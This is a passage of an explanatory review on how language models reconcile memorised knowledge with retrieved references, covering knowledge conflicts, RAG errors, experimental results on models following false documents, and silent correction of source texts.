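# How language models combine their own knowledge with outside references to correct factual errors

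## The two sources and the ways they can disagree

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers set its parameters, usually billions of numbers, by training it on an enormous body of text, and the parameters come to store a good deal of the text's information about the world. Researchers call what a model can state without being shown a document its *parametric knowledge*, or often just its memory. An answer that uses only this knowledge is a *closed-book answer*.

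The other source is a *reference*, meaning any outside text or data that the model receives while it answers, such as a web page, an encyclopedia passage or a table. Either source can be wrong or lack facts that the other has, so a system that uses both to correct errors has to choose what to keep from each.

### What memory holds

A model's memory is most reliable on subjects that people write about often. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, generated 14,000 questions from the Wikidata database and used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every type of question. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 scored 19 percent and a much smaller model scored 16 percent, so extra size helped mainly with well-known subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested newer models, including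 GPT-5, on long answers about rivers, disasters and cars. In English, every model tested was less accurate on rare subjects than on well-known ones.

A model can have plenty of material on a famous physicist and still give the wrong year for his prize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that prominence improves a model's knowledge of names much more than its knowledge of dates, which fits the idea that each fact needs enough mentions of its own. Almost any four-digit number looks plausible as a year, and questions about founding years drew wrong answers 37 to 47 percent of the time, compared with under 1 percent for questions about capital cities.

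A model may have stored facts that it fails to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates storage from recall. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, and as known only if the model also answers four ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts, yet failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering directly. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages, but could directly recall only 63 percent of those, against 85 percent for the most-viewed fifth. When the models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had previously missed.

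*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports much bleaker results. It tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English, eight times each. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93 percent of the facts counted as unknown. Moving from a 12-billion to a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 nearly doubled the share known in Arabic, from 6.5 to 12.9 percent, but left over 80 percent unknown. The paper concludes that the models lack this knowledge, because more than nine in ten of the unknown facts never appeared in any of the eight attempts. But its questions did not include the original passage, as Calderon and colleagues' test for storage did, so the models may have stored some of those facts without being able to recall them. Its models were also weaker and its facts more obscure than those in Calderon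 and colleagues' study. Whether a fact is stored or missing matters in practice, because more reasoning may help a model recall a stored fact, while a missing one has to come from a reference.

The simplest gap in a model's memory is recent events, because its training data stops at some date and the model stays in use long afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a training cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1, 2026. The physics Nobel is announced in early October, so that model's memory cannot contain the 2026 laureates.

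### Putting references in front of the model

The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. A search component, the retriever, uses the question to fetch passages from a collection such as Wikipedia or the open web. The system adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models*, point out that the model's parameters stay unchanged. A closed-book answer comes from P(answer | question) and a RAG answer from P(answer | question, references), with the same model computing both. The model's memory therefore still influences every word of a RAG answer, and nothing in the finished text shows whether a claim came from memory or from the references.

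RAG can also introduce errors. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question, its answers changed from wrong to right on 17 percent of the questions and from right to wrong on 10 percent. The paragraph contained the correct answer for 88 percent of the first group but only 14 percent of the second, so bad search results caused most of the new errors.

### Claims, and an example to work with

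Because an answer can be partly right and partly wrong, most correction methods work on *claims*. A claim is a single statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own. "He won it the year after" is not a claim, because nobody can check it without knowing who "he" is and what he won.

Suppose a model, working closed-book, drafts a short text on two Nobel Prizes that breaks down into five claims:

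- (a) Pierre Agostini shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics.
- (b) Alain Aspect shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.
- (c) The 2022 prize was for experiments with entangled photons.
- (d) The 2023 prize was for attosecond pulses of light.
- (e) Three people shared each prize.

The references are the two official announcements. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) awarded that year's prize to Alain Aspect, John Clauser and Anton Zeilinger for experiments with entangled photons, particles of light that behave as a single unit even when far apart. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2023) awarded the 2023 prize to Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier for methods of making light pulses that last attoseconds, or billionths of a billionth of a second. Claims (c), (d) and (e) are therefore true, and (a) and (b) are false.

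The two false claims form a *swapped association*, in which real items are paired wrongly. Both men are physics laureates and both years had a prize, so every name and date in the draft appears in the references. A check that only looked for familiar names would pass the whole text.

### Three kinds of conflict

A *knowledge conflict* exists when two sources support incompatible claims. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), provides the usual classification, which sorts conflicts by where the two claims are found.

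**Memory against reference.** The draft's claims (a) and (b) contradict the announcements. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts to two main causes: either the world has changed since training, or someone has put false information into the reference. The model should trust the reference in the first case but not in the second. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives an example of the first cause, in which a model's memory has Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, while a current document names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024.

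Retrieved documents often contradict each other. Liu and Roth cite a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for 25 percent of unambiguous factual questions. The causes include misinformation, outdated information and shared names. For example, a search for George Washington's occupation can return a page about the president and another about a jazz trombonist, both correct.

A model's own knowledge can be inconsistent. It can answer the same question differently when the question is reworded, usually because its training texts disagreed. The survey reports a 13 percent inconsistency rate for GPT-4 on reworded commonsense questions, and much higher rates for earlier models. Newer evidence is mixed. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests across 13 models and found no significant effect of rephrasing. However, they deliberately chose facts that do not change over time and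 have a single answer, which excludes the material on which training texts are most likely to disagree.

A model can learn that a fact has changed and still give the old answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) questioned models about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's map. On one set of questions about units that had been absorbed into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89 percent of the time when the prompt didn't mention a date. Yet many models had learned of the change and could give the new answer when a question named the reform. Whether those models seemed up to date therefore depended on how the question was worded.

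The direction of a question also affects recall, even for stable facts. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 percent when it reversed that order. A model might correctly list Aspect when asked who won in 2022 but give the wrong year when asked when Aspect won.

### Four cases, and what to do in each

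For any question, each source either contains an answer or does not. *UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) built a test around the four possible combinations. A source contains an answer only if it has enough information to answer the question, which a passage on the right topic may not. The examples below assume that the only references are the two Nobel announcements.

| Where an answer exists | What a good system does | Example |
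|---|---|---|
| In both sources, with different answers | Disputed; UniKnow requires the reference's answer | When did Alain Aspect share the prize? |
| In memory only | Answers from memory and ignores the reference | Is Vienna the capital of Austria? (The 2022 text gives Zeilinger's university there and no more.) |
| In the reference only | Answers from the reference | What did Anne L'Huillier discover in 1987, if the model cannot recall it? |
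| In neither | Abstains, that is, declines to commit to an answer | What did Anton Zeilinger do with his share of the money? |

The sources may also agree, as they do on claims (c) to (e). This agreement is some evidence that the claims are correct, but it is weaker if the training data included the same page that the retriever found.

Kim and colleagues sampled ten closed-book answers to each question to decide which case it belonged to. They treated the answer as in the model's memory if seven or more samples were correct and as absent if none were, and they set aside the questions in between. This method works in a laboratory because the experimenter has the answer key, but a deployed system has to estimate what is in its memory without one.

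Three of the four rows are fairly uncontroversial as goals, but they are hard to meet together in practice. Methods that always answered did well when only memory could help, but made up answers when neither source could. Methods that could abstain sometimes did so even when the answer was in memory. Kim and colleagues got the best overall results by fine-tuning models (training them further) on equal shares of all four cases. On TriviaQA questions, their version of Llama 3 8B answered about 69 percent correctly, abstained on 18 percent and got 12 percent wrong. Without conflicting passages in the training mix, the share of correct answers fell by only two percentage points, but wrong answers rose to about 30 percent because the model almost stopped abstaining.

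Researchers disagree about the top row. Kim and colleagues tell the model to prefer the reference because outside text is generally more current and closer to the task. They state that this rule assumes every reference is true. Their own test material fits that assumption poorly, since they made the conflicting passages by having another model replace the correct answer with a different one. In one example, the passage says that a Diana Ross song, really the theme from *Mahogany*, is the theme from *Topaz*, and the model is marked correct for answering *Topaz*. The test usefully measures whether a model follows a document, but it cannot show that following the document leads to true answers.

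Other methods covered in the survey by Xu and colleagues rely on memory to resist misinformation, or report the two answers separately. Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* that a model should notice the conflict, locate the exact point of disagreement and give both answers. The models they tested were good at noticing conflicts but poor at locating the disagreement. *ReCon* (2026) trains models on cases where memory is right and every supplied document is wrong, and on cases where memory is wrong and one document can correct it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) argue in *Task Matters* that the right balance between memory and documents depends on what the user has asked for, which counts against a fixed preference for either source.

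Always favoring the reference over the model's memory is probably safe for the Nobel draft, where the reference is the awarding body's own announcement. That rule is much harder to defend when the reference is whatever a web search returns. Experiments disagree widely on which source models actually follow. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts one experiment in which models kept to memory 47 percent of the time with another in which they followed the document 96 percent of the time.

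### Selecting, fusing and editing

Systems that draw on both sources do one of three things with them, and papers do not always keep the three apart.

*Selecting* means taking one source's answer whole. Mallen and colleagues built an early example, Adaptive Retrieval, which answers from memory when the subject's page views are above a threshold and fetches a document otherwise. Its best version reached 46.5 percent accuracy on their questions, 5.3 points above the best system that used the same method for every question. Selection takes little compute, but its answer can be no better than the better of the two candidates, so if the draft has one fact right and the reference has another, one of them is lost.

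*Fusion* means combining the content of two or more sources into one answer. A fused text on the prizes could keep the draft's explanation of what each award was for, take all six names from the announcements and add L'Huillier's 1987 discovery. The result can be more complete than either source, but the model has to rewrite everything and can again pair names with the wrong year.

*Editing* starts from a finished draft and changes only what is wrong. Here the edit swaps Aspect and Agostini and leaves claims (c), (d) and (e) unchanged. The editor must first find the faulty claims, and an editor that looks only for errors will miss what the draft left out.

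The word "editing" has another meaning in this literature. Feng and colleagues use "knowledge editing" for a family of methods, some of which change a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer from then on. Correcting the Nobel draft leaves the model unchanged, so it may swap the two men again the next time someone asks.

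## What models do when a document contradicts what they know

The simplest RAG system puts a document in the prompt and does nothing more to settle disagreements, so the result depends on how the model tends to handle them. Early studies of this behavior seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* contrasts 47 percent reliance on memory in one experiment with 96 percent reliance on the document in another, but the two experiments used very different documents, and the 47 percent figure is doubtful.

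### Swapped names and fluent falsehoods

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made their contradictory documents by find-and-replace. They took a passage that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name, so that one passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. Their main model was T5, which they had trained to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that T5 answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and measured its behavior on the altered ones with the *memorization ratio*:

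M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio ignores all other answers. A model that gives the original 20 percent of the time, the substitute 50 percent and something else 30 percent scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 percent.

In the paper, a model trained on the Natural Questions dataset went back to the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75 percent of the time. In a sample of 40 responses that matched neither name, 47.5 percent were invented answers.

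Much of this reliance on memorized answers came from how the researchers had trained the model. The memorization ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from the training set and 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. It also rose when the training passages were less relevant, presumably because the model had learned that passages were often useless. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on training-set questions to 2.6 percent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on TriviaQA for a model trained with many passages per question.

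A low ratio is also hard to interpret. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have known the original answer, in which case it had no knowledge that conflicted with the document. Longpre and colleagues' filter doesn't rule this out, because T5 was given the correct passage when it passed.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, thought that find-and-replace made the false documents too easy to spot. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument still points to Washington. They had ChatGPT write new passages instead, in four steps:

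1. Ask the model under test for a closed-book answer and some supporting background.
2. Choose a different answer and have ChatGPT write a passage arguing for it.
3. Use a separate model to check that each passage really supports its answer.
4. Show the model its own background text and drop the question if its answer changes.

The last step left only answers that the model gave consistently. On PopQA, the question set built by Mallen and colleagues, models abandoned most of these answers when all the evidence contradicted them. ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7 percent (the source of the 96 percent figure), GPT-4's was 8.9 percent, and PaLM 2's was 15.8 percent. With find-and-replace passages, the same models mostly kept their own answers. Since the models and questions were the same, the difference is good evidence that fluent, coherent text is more persuasive. Some of the switches were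 corrections, because ChatGPT's closed-book answers were wrong about as often as they were right, and when they were wrong the new passage supported the correct answer.

The models were much less likely to accept a contradicting passage when another passage supported their own answer. GPT-4 kept its answer about 65 percent of the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it, and 50 percent of the time when one supported it and two contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this *confirmation bias* and found it was strongest for well-known subjects.

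### Implausible values and weak confidence

Models can also reject a document when its error is too implausible. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, their model still gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions like those in its training data. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error in steps, using 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They multiplied most numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with variants ranging from a similar real name to a joke name.

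Models adopted small errors from documents more often than large ones. For a drug with a maximum daily dose of 30 mg, GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document gave 45, but kept its own answer of 20 when the document gave 300. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". This is discouraging for errors like those in the Nobel draft, because a document that dated Alain Aspect's prize one year off would look plausible.

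Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their closed-book answer, as measured by the probability they gave to its words. For every 10-point increase in that probability, the chance of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject area. Models also followed the document less when the prompt invited them to use their own judgment.

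Overall, GPT-4o dropped a correct answer in favor of a wrong document 60.8 percent of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3 percent of the time. Both accepted a correct document about 90 percent of the time when their own answer was wrong, so Claude Opus was better at telling good documents from bad ones, not just less likely to follow documents in general. Adding four related documents lowered both rates. In that comparison, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 24 percent of the time, down from 29, and correct ones 78 percent of the time, down from 90.

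The answer key has some errors. One published example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 meters of speed skating, which would require averaging over 700 kilometers per hour. The test also contains far more false documents than a normal search would return, so its rates measure how models respond to a false document, not how often RAG systems fail.

### Three situations, five newer models

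*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* argues that the earlier studies disagree because they tested different situations. When the model sees only a single document, the quality of the text matters most. When the model's own answer is also an option, the most important factor is how well the model knows the fact. When the instructions specify which source to use, they outweigh everything else.

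The study's 450 questions come from PopQA and divide equally into little-known, moderately known and well-known subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views. For each question, the author drew a false answer of the right type and stated it in one flat sentence, for example naming David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. Five models answered under four conditions:

- closed-book;
- with the false sentence placed before the question;
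- with the false sentence and a reminder of the model's closed-book answer, all in one message;
- with the false sentence in a second message, after the model's closed-book answer already stood in the conversation as its own reply.

These conditions took 8,970 calls to the models, and another 1,000 calls tested explicit instructions on 100 of the questions. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the false sentence.

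| Model | False sentence alone | Reminder of own answer | After answering in an earlier turn | Earlier turn, well-known subjects only | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

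A single unsupported sentence overrode almost every answer from most of these models. They changed their answers less often when they had already given them in an earlier turn, although Gemini's rate hardly differed. DeepSeek's low figure in that case partly reflects hedging, since about a quarter of its responses gave neither answer.

The models followed the document less often when the subject was better known. After an earlier turn, Claude followed the false sentence 95.3 percent of the time for little-known subjects and 71.7 percent for well-known ones. In a regression on the logarithm of page views, each unit increase lowered the odds of following the document by 31 to 40 percent, depending on the model. Gemini's trend was weak and was not statistically significant under some ways of counting hedged answers.

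Instructions had the largest effect. Every model followed the document essentially 100 percent of the time when told to use only the document. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the document 12 percent of the time or less when told to use their own knowledge. Gemini can therefore answer from its own knowledge when a document contradicts it, but it doesn't do so by default.

Although the author writes that only the structure of the conversation changed between the single-message and two-message conditions, the second message also told the model that a new source disagreed. That warning could account for part of the drop from 99.1 to 85.1 percent. Similarly, the instruction to use its own knowledge came with a warning that the document might contain errors. These warnings make it impossible to tell how much of the change came from the commitment or the instruction alone.

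The study has other limits. It is the work of one independent researcher, and its only dataset leans heavily towards directors, authors and genres. The false answers were selected at random, so some were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Without a document, the models were right only 40 to 62 percent of the time, so a model that didn't accept the false sentence often kept a wrong answer of its own. The study didn't vary the quality of its documents, so its explanation of how models treat a lone document relies on earlier work, chiefly that of Xie and colleagues. Its reporting is also loose in places. The 47 percent figure is one example. Another is how often GPT-5.5 followed the document on well-known facts, which is 94.6 percent in the discussion but 71.0 percent in the results. The effects of instructions are too large to result from such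 slips, but the exact percentages may not hold for other prompts or subjects.

It is also unclear whether fame is the best predictor of resistance. Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that her group found how often a fact changes to be a stronger predictor. Models readily gave up answers about facts that never change but kept their answers about things that change regularly. Users need nearly the opposite, since changeable facts most often need updating from a document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested a similar idea by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found no effect. But its questions are mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and for these, edit counts are a poor guide to whether the answer has changed.

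### Wording, and whose claim it is

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that changing a few words in a prompt can greatly change how often a model answers from memory. They gave 31 open-weight models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. In the standard question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it remembered. When they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it did so 95 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 2 to 95 percent. Any rate measured with a single prompt, including those in the table above, therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

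Some older findings held up in this larger test. Larger models relied more on memory, as Longpre and colleagues had found for T5, partly because small models know less. The smallest couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so when they followed the document, it was mostly because they didn't know the answer. In all 31 models, a fluent passage supporting the false claim also switched more answers to that claim than a bare sentence did.

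Other findings held only for some models. In 17 of the 31, the model resisted false statements more when they were about well-known countries, but this was not true of Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much text may firmly store facts about even obscure countries. *Post-training*, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral 3.

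In a chatbot, the user can make claims too. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic, with a right or wrong assertion from a user, a document, both or neither. They then used a regression to estimate how much each source, including the model's own knowledge, changed the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the commonsense questions, already knowing the answer multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct assertion from a document by 10.5, and one from a user by 7.9.

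Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. Post-training strengthened this preference. The Llama models leaned slightly towards users before post-training and towards documents afterwards. The preference almost disappeared when the assertions were more natural and specific to the question, which suggests that persuasive content can outweigh a label identifying its source.

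The models were poor at telling correct assertions from wrong ones. On average, they adopted a correct assertion 78 to 90 percent of the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept their own correct answer only 31 to 41 percent of the time when given a wrong assertion. On the commonsense questions, a wrong assertion reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 7.3 bits, or a factor of about 160.

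Telling one Qwen3 model to rely only on its own knowledge raised its resistance to wrong assertions from 45 to 57 percent, without reducing its acceptance of correct ones. Further training on all the combinations of sources had a larger effect on another Qwen3 model, raising its resistance from 18 to 67 percent, but it also lowered the model's acceptance of correct assertions from 92 to 65 percent.

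All of these experiments use artificial contradictions, and most use very short ones. Augenstein reports that when her group studied text retrieved for real claims, the text rarely conflicted with what the models knew, and the models rejected it less often than artificial tests suggest. The models relied most on text that closely resembled the question and on pages from fact-checkers, which tend to be direct and assertive. They were less faithful to long documents.

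### Inside the model

Each layer of a language model contains *attention heads*, small components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used prompts that stated false capitals to find a *memory head*, which pushes the prediction towards the remembered answer, and an *in-context head*, which pushes it towards the answer in the prompt. Across nearly 63,000 examples, turning down the memory head alone switched more than 80 percent of predictions to the prompt's answer and eliminated the remembered answer.

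*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored every attention head in a model by how much it contributed to the remembered answer and to the document's answer. It labels the top 5 percent for each answer memory heads and context heads, respectively. The two groups carry different information to the final position, and the paper places the conflict where the model combines this information. Fouilhé and colleagues tracked which answer ranked higher after each layer and found a clear gap between the two only in the second half of the network.

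Turning down a model's memory heads may make it favor a document on one prompt but not on another, because the heads do not have fixed roles. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of adjusting several heads do not simply add up. The method in that paper discards heads with inconsistent effects before adjusting any.

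Some heads may respond to whatever is in the prompt, whether or not it conflicts with anything. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) identifies a set of "entrainment heads" using prompts that contain no conflict. Such crude copying would explain a result from Fouilhé and colleagues. When they changed the false statement to say that a city was *not* the capital, the smallest Pythia model was almost as likely to name that city as when the statement said it was, while the largest became 42 percentage points less likely to name it.

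Even an irrelevant passage can stop a model from using what it knows. Xie and colleagues added a single off-topic passage to questions that the models had answered consistently without one. ChatGPT then gave its own answer only 9.8 percent of the time and chose "uncertain" 72 percent of the time. Llama 2 7B chose an answer based on the off-topic passage 92 percent of the time. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) also found that passages suppressed recall in every model and type of knowledge it tested, though less when the passage was irrelevant. Instructions such as "Trust Yourself" restored much, but not all, of the lost recall.

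Researchers have not settled why a document suppresses a model's stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites two known faults: attention heads that lose track of the document, and other components that overwrite it with stored knowledge. Both would weaken the document's influence, so neither explains the suppression. The effect of irrelevant text varies by model. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one Pythia model's acceptance of the false capital rose from 29 to 93 percent, while one Ministral model's fell by 39 percentage points.

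A useless search result can therefore make a RAG system get a question wrong that the model would have answered correctly on its own. This may explain some of the cases in Mallen and colleagues' test where GPT-3 was right without search results but wrong when given bad ones.

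## Faithfulness to a source and truth about the world

Most of the experiments in the previous section measured *faithfulness*, the agreement between an answer and its reference, by counting how often a model followed a document. *Factuality* is the agreement between an answer and the world. If the reference is wrong about something, an answer on that point can't be both faithful and factual.

| | True | False |
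|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The 2022 Nobel announcement names Alain Aspect, and the answer dates his prize to 2022. | A forum joke recommends glue for keeping cheese on pizza, and the answer passes on the advice. |
| Unfaithful | A student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher, and a summary of the essay calls him Chinese. | The 2022 announcement names Aspect, and the answer dates his prize to 2023. |

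Facts that the reference doesn't mention are harder to classify. If an answer about Anton Zeilinger adds that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the announcement neither contradicts nor supports the addition. Strict definitions of faithfulness count such additions as errors, while looser ones count only contradictions.

### Repeating a source's mistake

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, to all US users of its search engine. People soon shared absurd examples, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In a post titled *AI Overviews*, Google said many of the circulating screenshots were fake but acknowledged the glue advice, which came from a discussion forum. The news site 9to5Google traced it to a Reddit comment about ten years old.

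Google built the overviews to show only information that top web results supported, and it argues in the post that this is why they generally don't make things up. The glue advice met this requirement, since a web page did recommend glue. An answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" met it too. Almost no serious pages discussed eating rocks, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the overview "faithfully linked" to that site, in Google's words.

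Google made more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. The ones it lists limit satire, limit the use of user posts where they could mislead, and stop overviews from appearing for nonsensical questions. These changes control which pages reach the model and when it answers, but none has the model check a page against its own knowledge of food. Filtering also has to keep up with new pages. 9to5Google later reported that AI Overviews was recommending glue again, this time based on news articles about the original mistake.

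### Correcting a text that should stay as it is

A model can also do harm by fixing an error. If a teacher asks for a summary of the essay on Confucius and the model silently corrects his nationality, the teacher won't see what the student wrote. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, call this *harmful factuality hallucination* and point to law, medicine and science as fields where people need to see a document's errors.

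The researchers replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia passages in two ways. For "hard" changes, a language model picked a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. For "soft" changes, they added random noise to the list of numbers that represents a name in BERT, an older model, and used the word in BERT's vocabulary closest to the result, which could turn Einstein into Bohr. Eight models then summarized the passages, rephrased them or answered questions about them. The researchers counted a silent correction whenever the output contained the original name but not the substitute.

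In the table of summary results, silent corrections look rare as a share of all altered names because a summary omits most names. The "if mentioned" columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show the share among names that the summary included, whether altered or corrected.

| Model | Soft changes, all names (%) | Soft changes, if mentioned (%) | Hard changes, all names (%) | Hard changes, if mentioned (%) |
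|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9 | 33 | 2.5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 32 | 2.1 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 19 | 1.5 | 8 |
| o1 | 3.9 | 25 | 1.9 | 10 |
| o4-mini | 7.7 | 41 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 20 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8 | 13 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9 | 6 | 1.5 | 5 |

Larger models generally made more silent corrections, presumably because they knew more of the original facts. The exception was o4-mini, a small model with the highest rates. Question answering showed a similar pattern. Given the altered passage and a choice between the original name and a hard substitute, GPT-4.1 chose the passage's version 64 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 83 percent. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, newer models accepted a lone false sentence far more readily. One likely reason for the difference is that the rest of an altered Wikipedia passage still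 points to the original name.

Some of these corrections may not have come from the model's memory. The soft method replaces even a name of several words with a single word, so the result can look like a typo that any careful editor would fix. The paper also appears to have altered only each name's first appearance, in which case a model could have copied the original from later in the passage. When Li and colleagues excluded names that appeared more than once, GPT-4o's rate for hard changes in the first quarter of a passage fell from 4.4 to 1.7 percent.

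To look for causes, they examined outputs that contained both the original name and the substitute, and found three patterns:

- **Error correction.** The model contrasts the two names, as in "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest mountain in the world".
- **Mixed-up references.** The model treats two names for one thing as two things, such as IBM and International Business Machines, or confuses two things that share a name.
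- **Conflation.** The model invents a link between separate people, for example by making Leonardo DiCaprio and Brad Pitt co-stars because a passage mentions both.

GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, rated error correction as the strongest pattern in its own summaries of the softly altered passages, while GPT-4o-mini's summaries leaned more towards conflation. These ratings are only indirect evidence about silent corrections, because the rated summaries used both names and silent corrections leave the substitute out. Summaries with both names were also less common than silent corrections. GPT-4.1 used both names for 1.4 percent of the soft changes and silently restored the original for 5.9 percent.

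Telling the models to use only the text and not their own knowledge roughly halved the silent corrections. GPT-4.1's rate on soft changes fell from over 5 percent to under 2.5 percent. The same instruction would be a poor choice for a search engine because it would discourage the model from questioning the advice about glue.

### How the task decides

Whether a model should repeat a source's mistakes or correct them depends on what the user wants to know. When a user asks for a summary, translation or quotation, the request is about the document, so the answer should keep its mistakes. Someone who asks when Aspect won his prize wants to know about the world, and the document is only evidence. A model can be faithful to the document and also correct it by reporting what the essay says about Confucius and adding, clearly marked as its own comment, that he was Chinese.

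Sun and colleagues measured how well models adjust to the task. They identified answers that a model gave consistently across several wordings of a question. Then they gave the model passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly, and varied the task. The model had to copy a sentence, answer only from the passage, answer only from its own knowledge, or give both views. In a further task, meant to resemble ordinary RAG, it received two passages that disagreed and no instruction about which to prefer.

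When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2 percent if the passage it was given agreed with that knowledge, 33.7 percent if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8 percent if the passage was absurd. The model also relied on its own knowledge when it had to answer only from the passage, scoring about 31 points lower if the passage was absurd than if it agreed with the model's own view. A conflict made little difference only when the task was to copy a sentence.

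GPT-5.2's answers may have been defensible even when it failed to follow the instruction, so the drop to 33.7 percent doesn't mean that it gave false answers two-thirds of the time. Each question in the datasets had at least two acceptable answers, and the plausible passages were real texts supporting a different one from the model's. This may also explain why instructions worked so much better in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, where the contradicting document was a single sentence with a randomly chosen false answer.

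When Sun and colleagues made a passage more persuasive by adding an explanation of why it differed from the model's view, models got better at answering from the passage but worse at answering from their own knowledge. Repeating the passage instead gave a similar benefit with less harm.

Models that grade other models' answers can make the same mistake. In one example, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil as home treatments for toothache. The model under test repeated this advice, and GPT-4o marked its answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was to report what the passage said. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 between the human graders.

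### One answer or several

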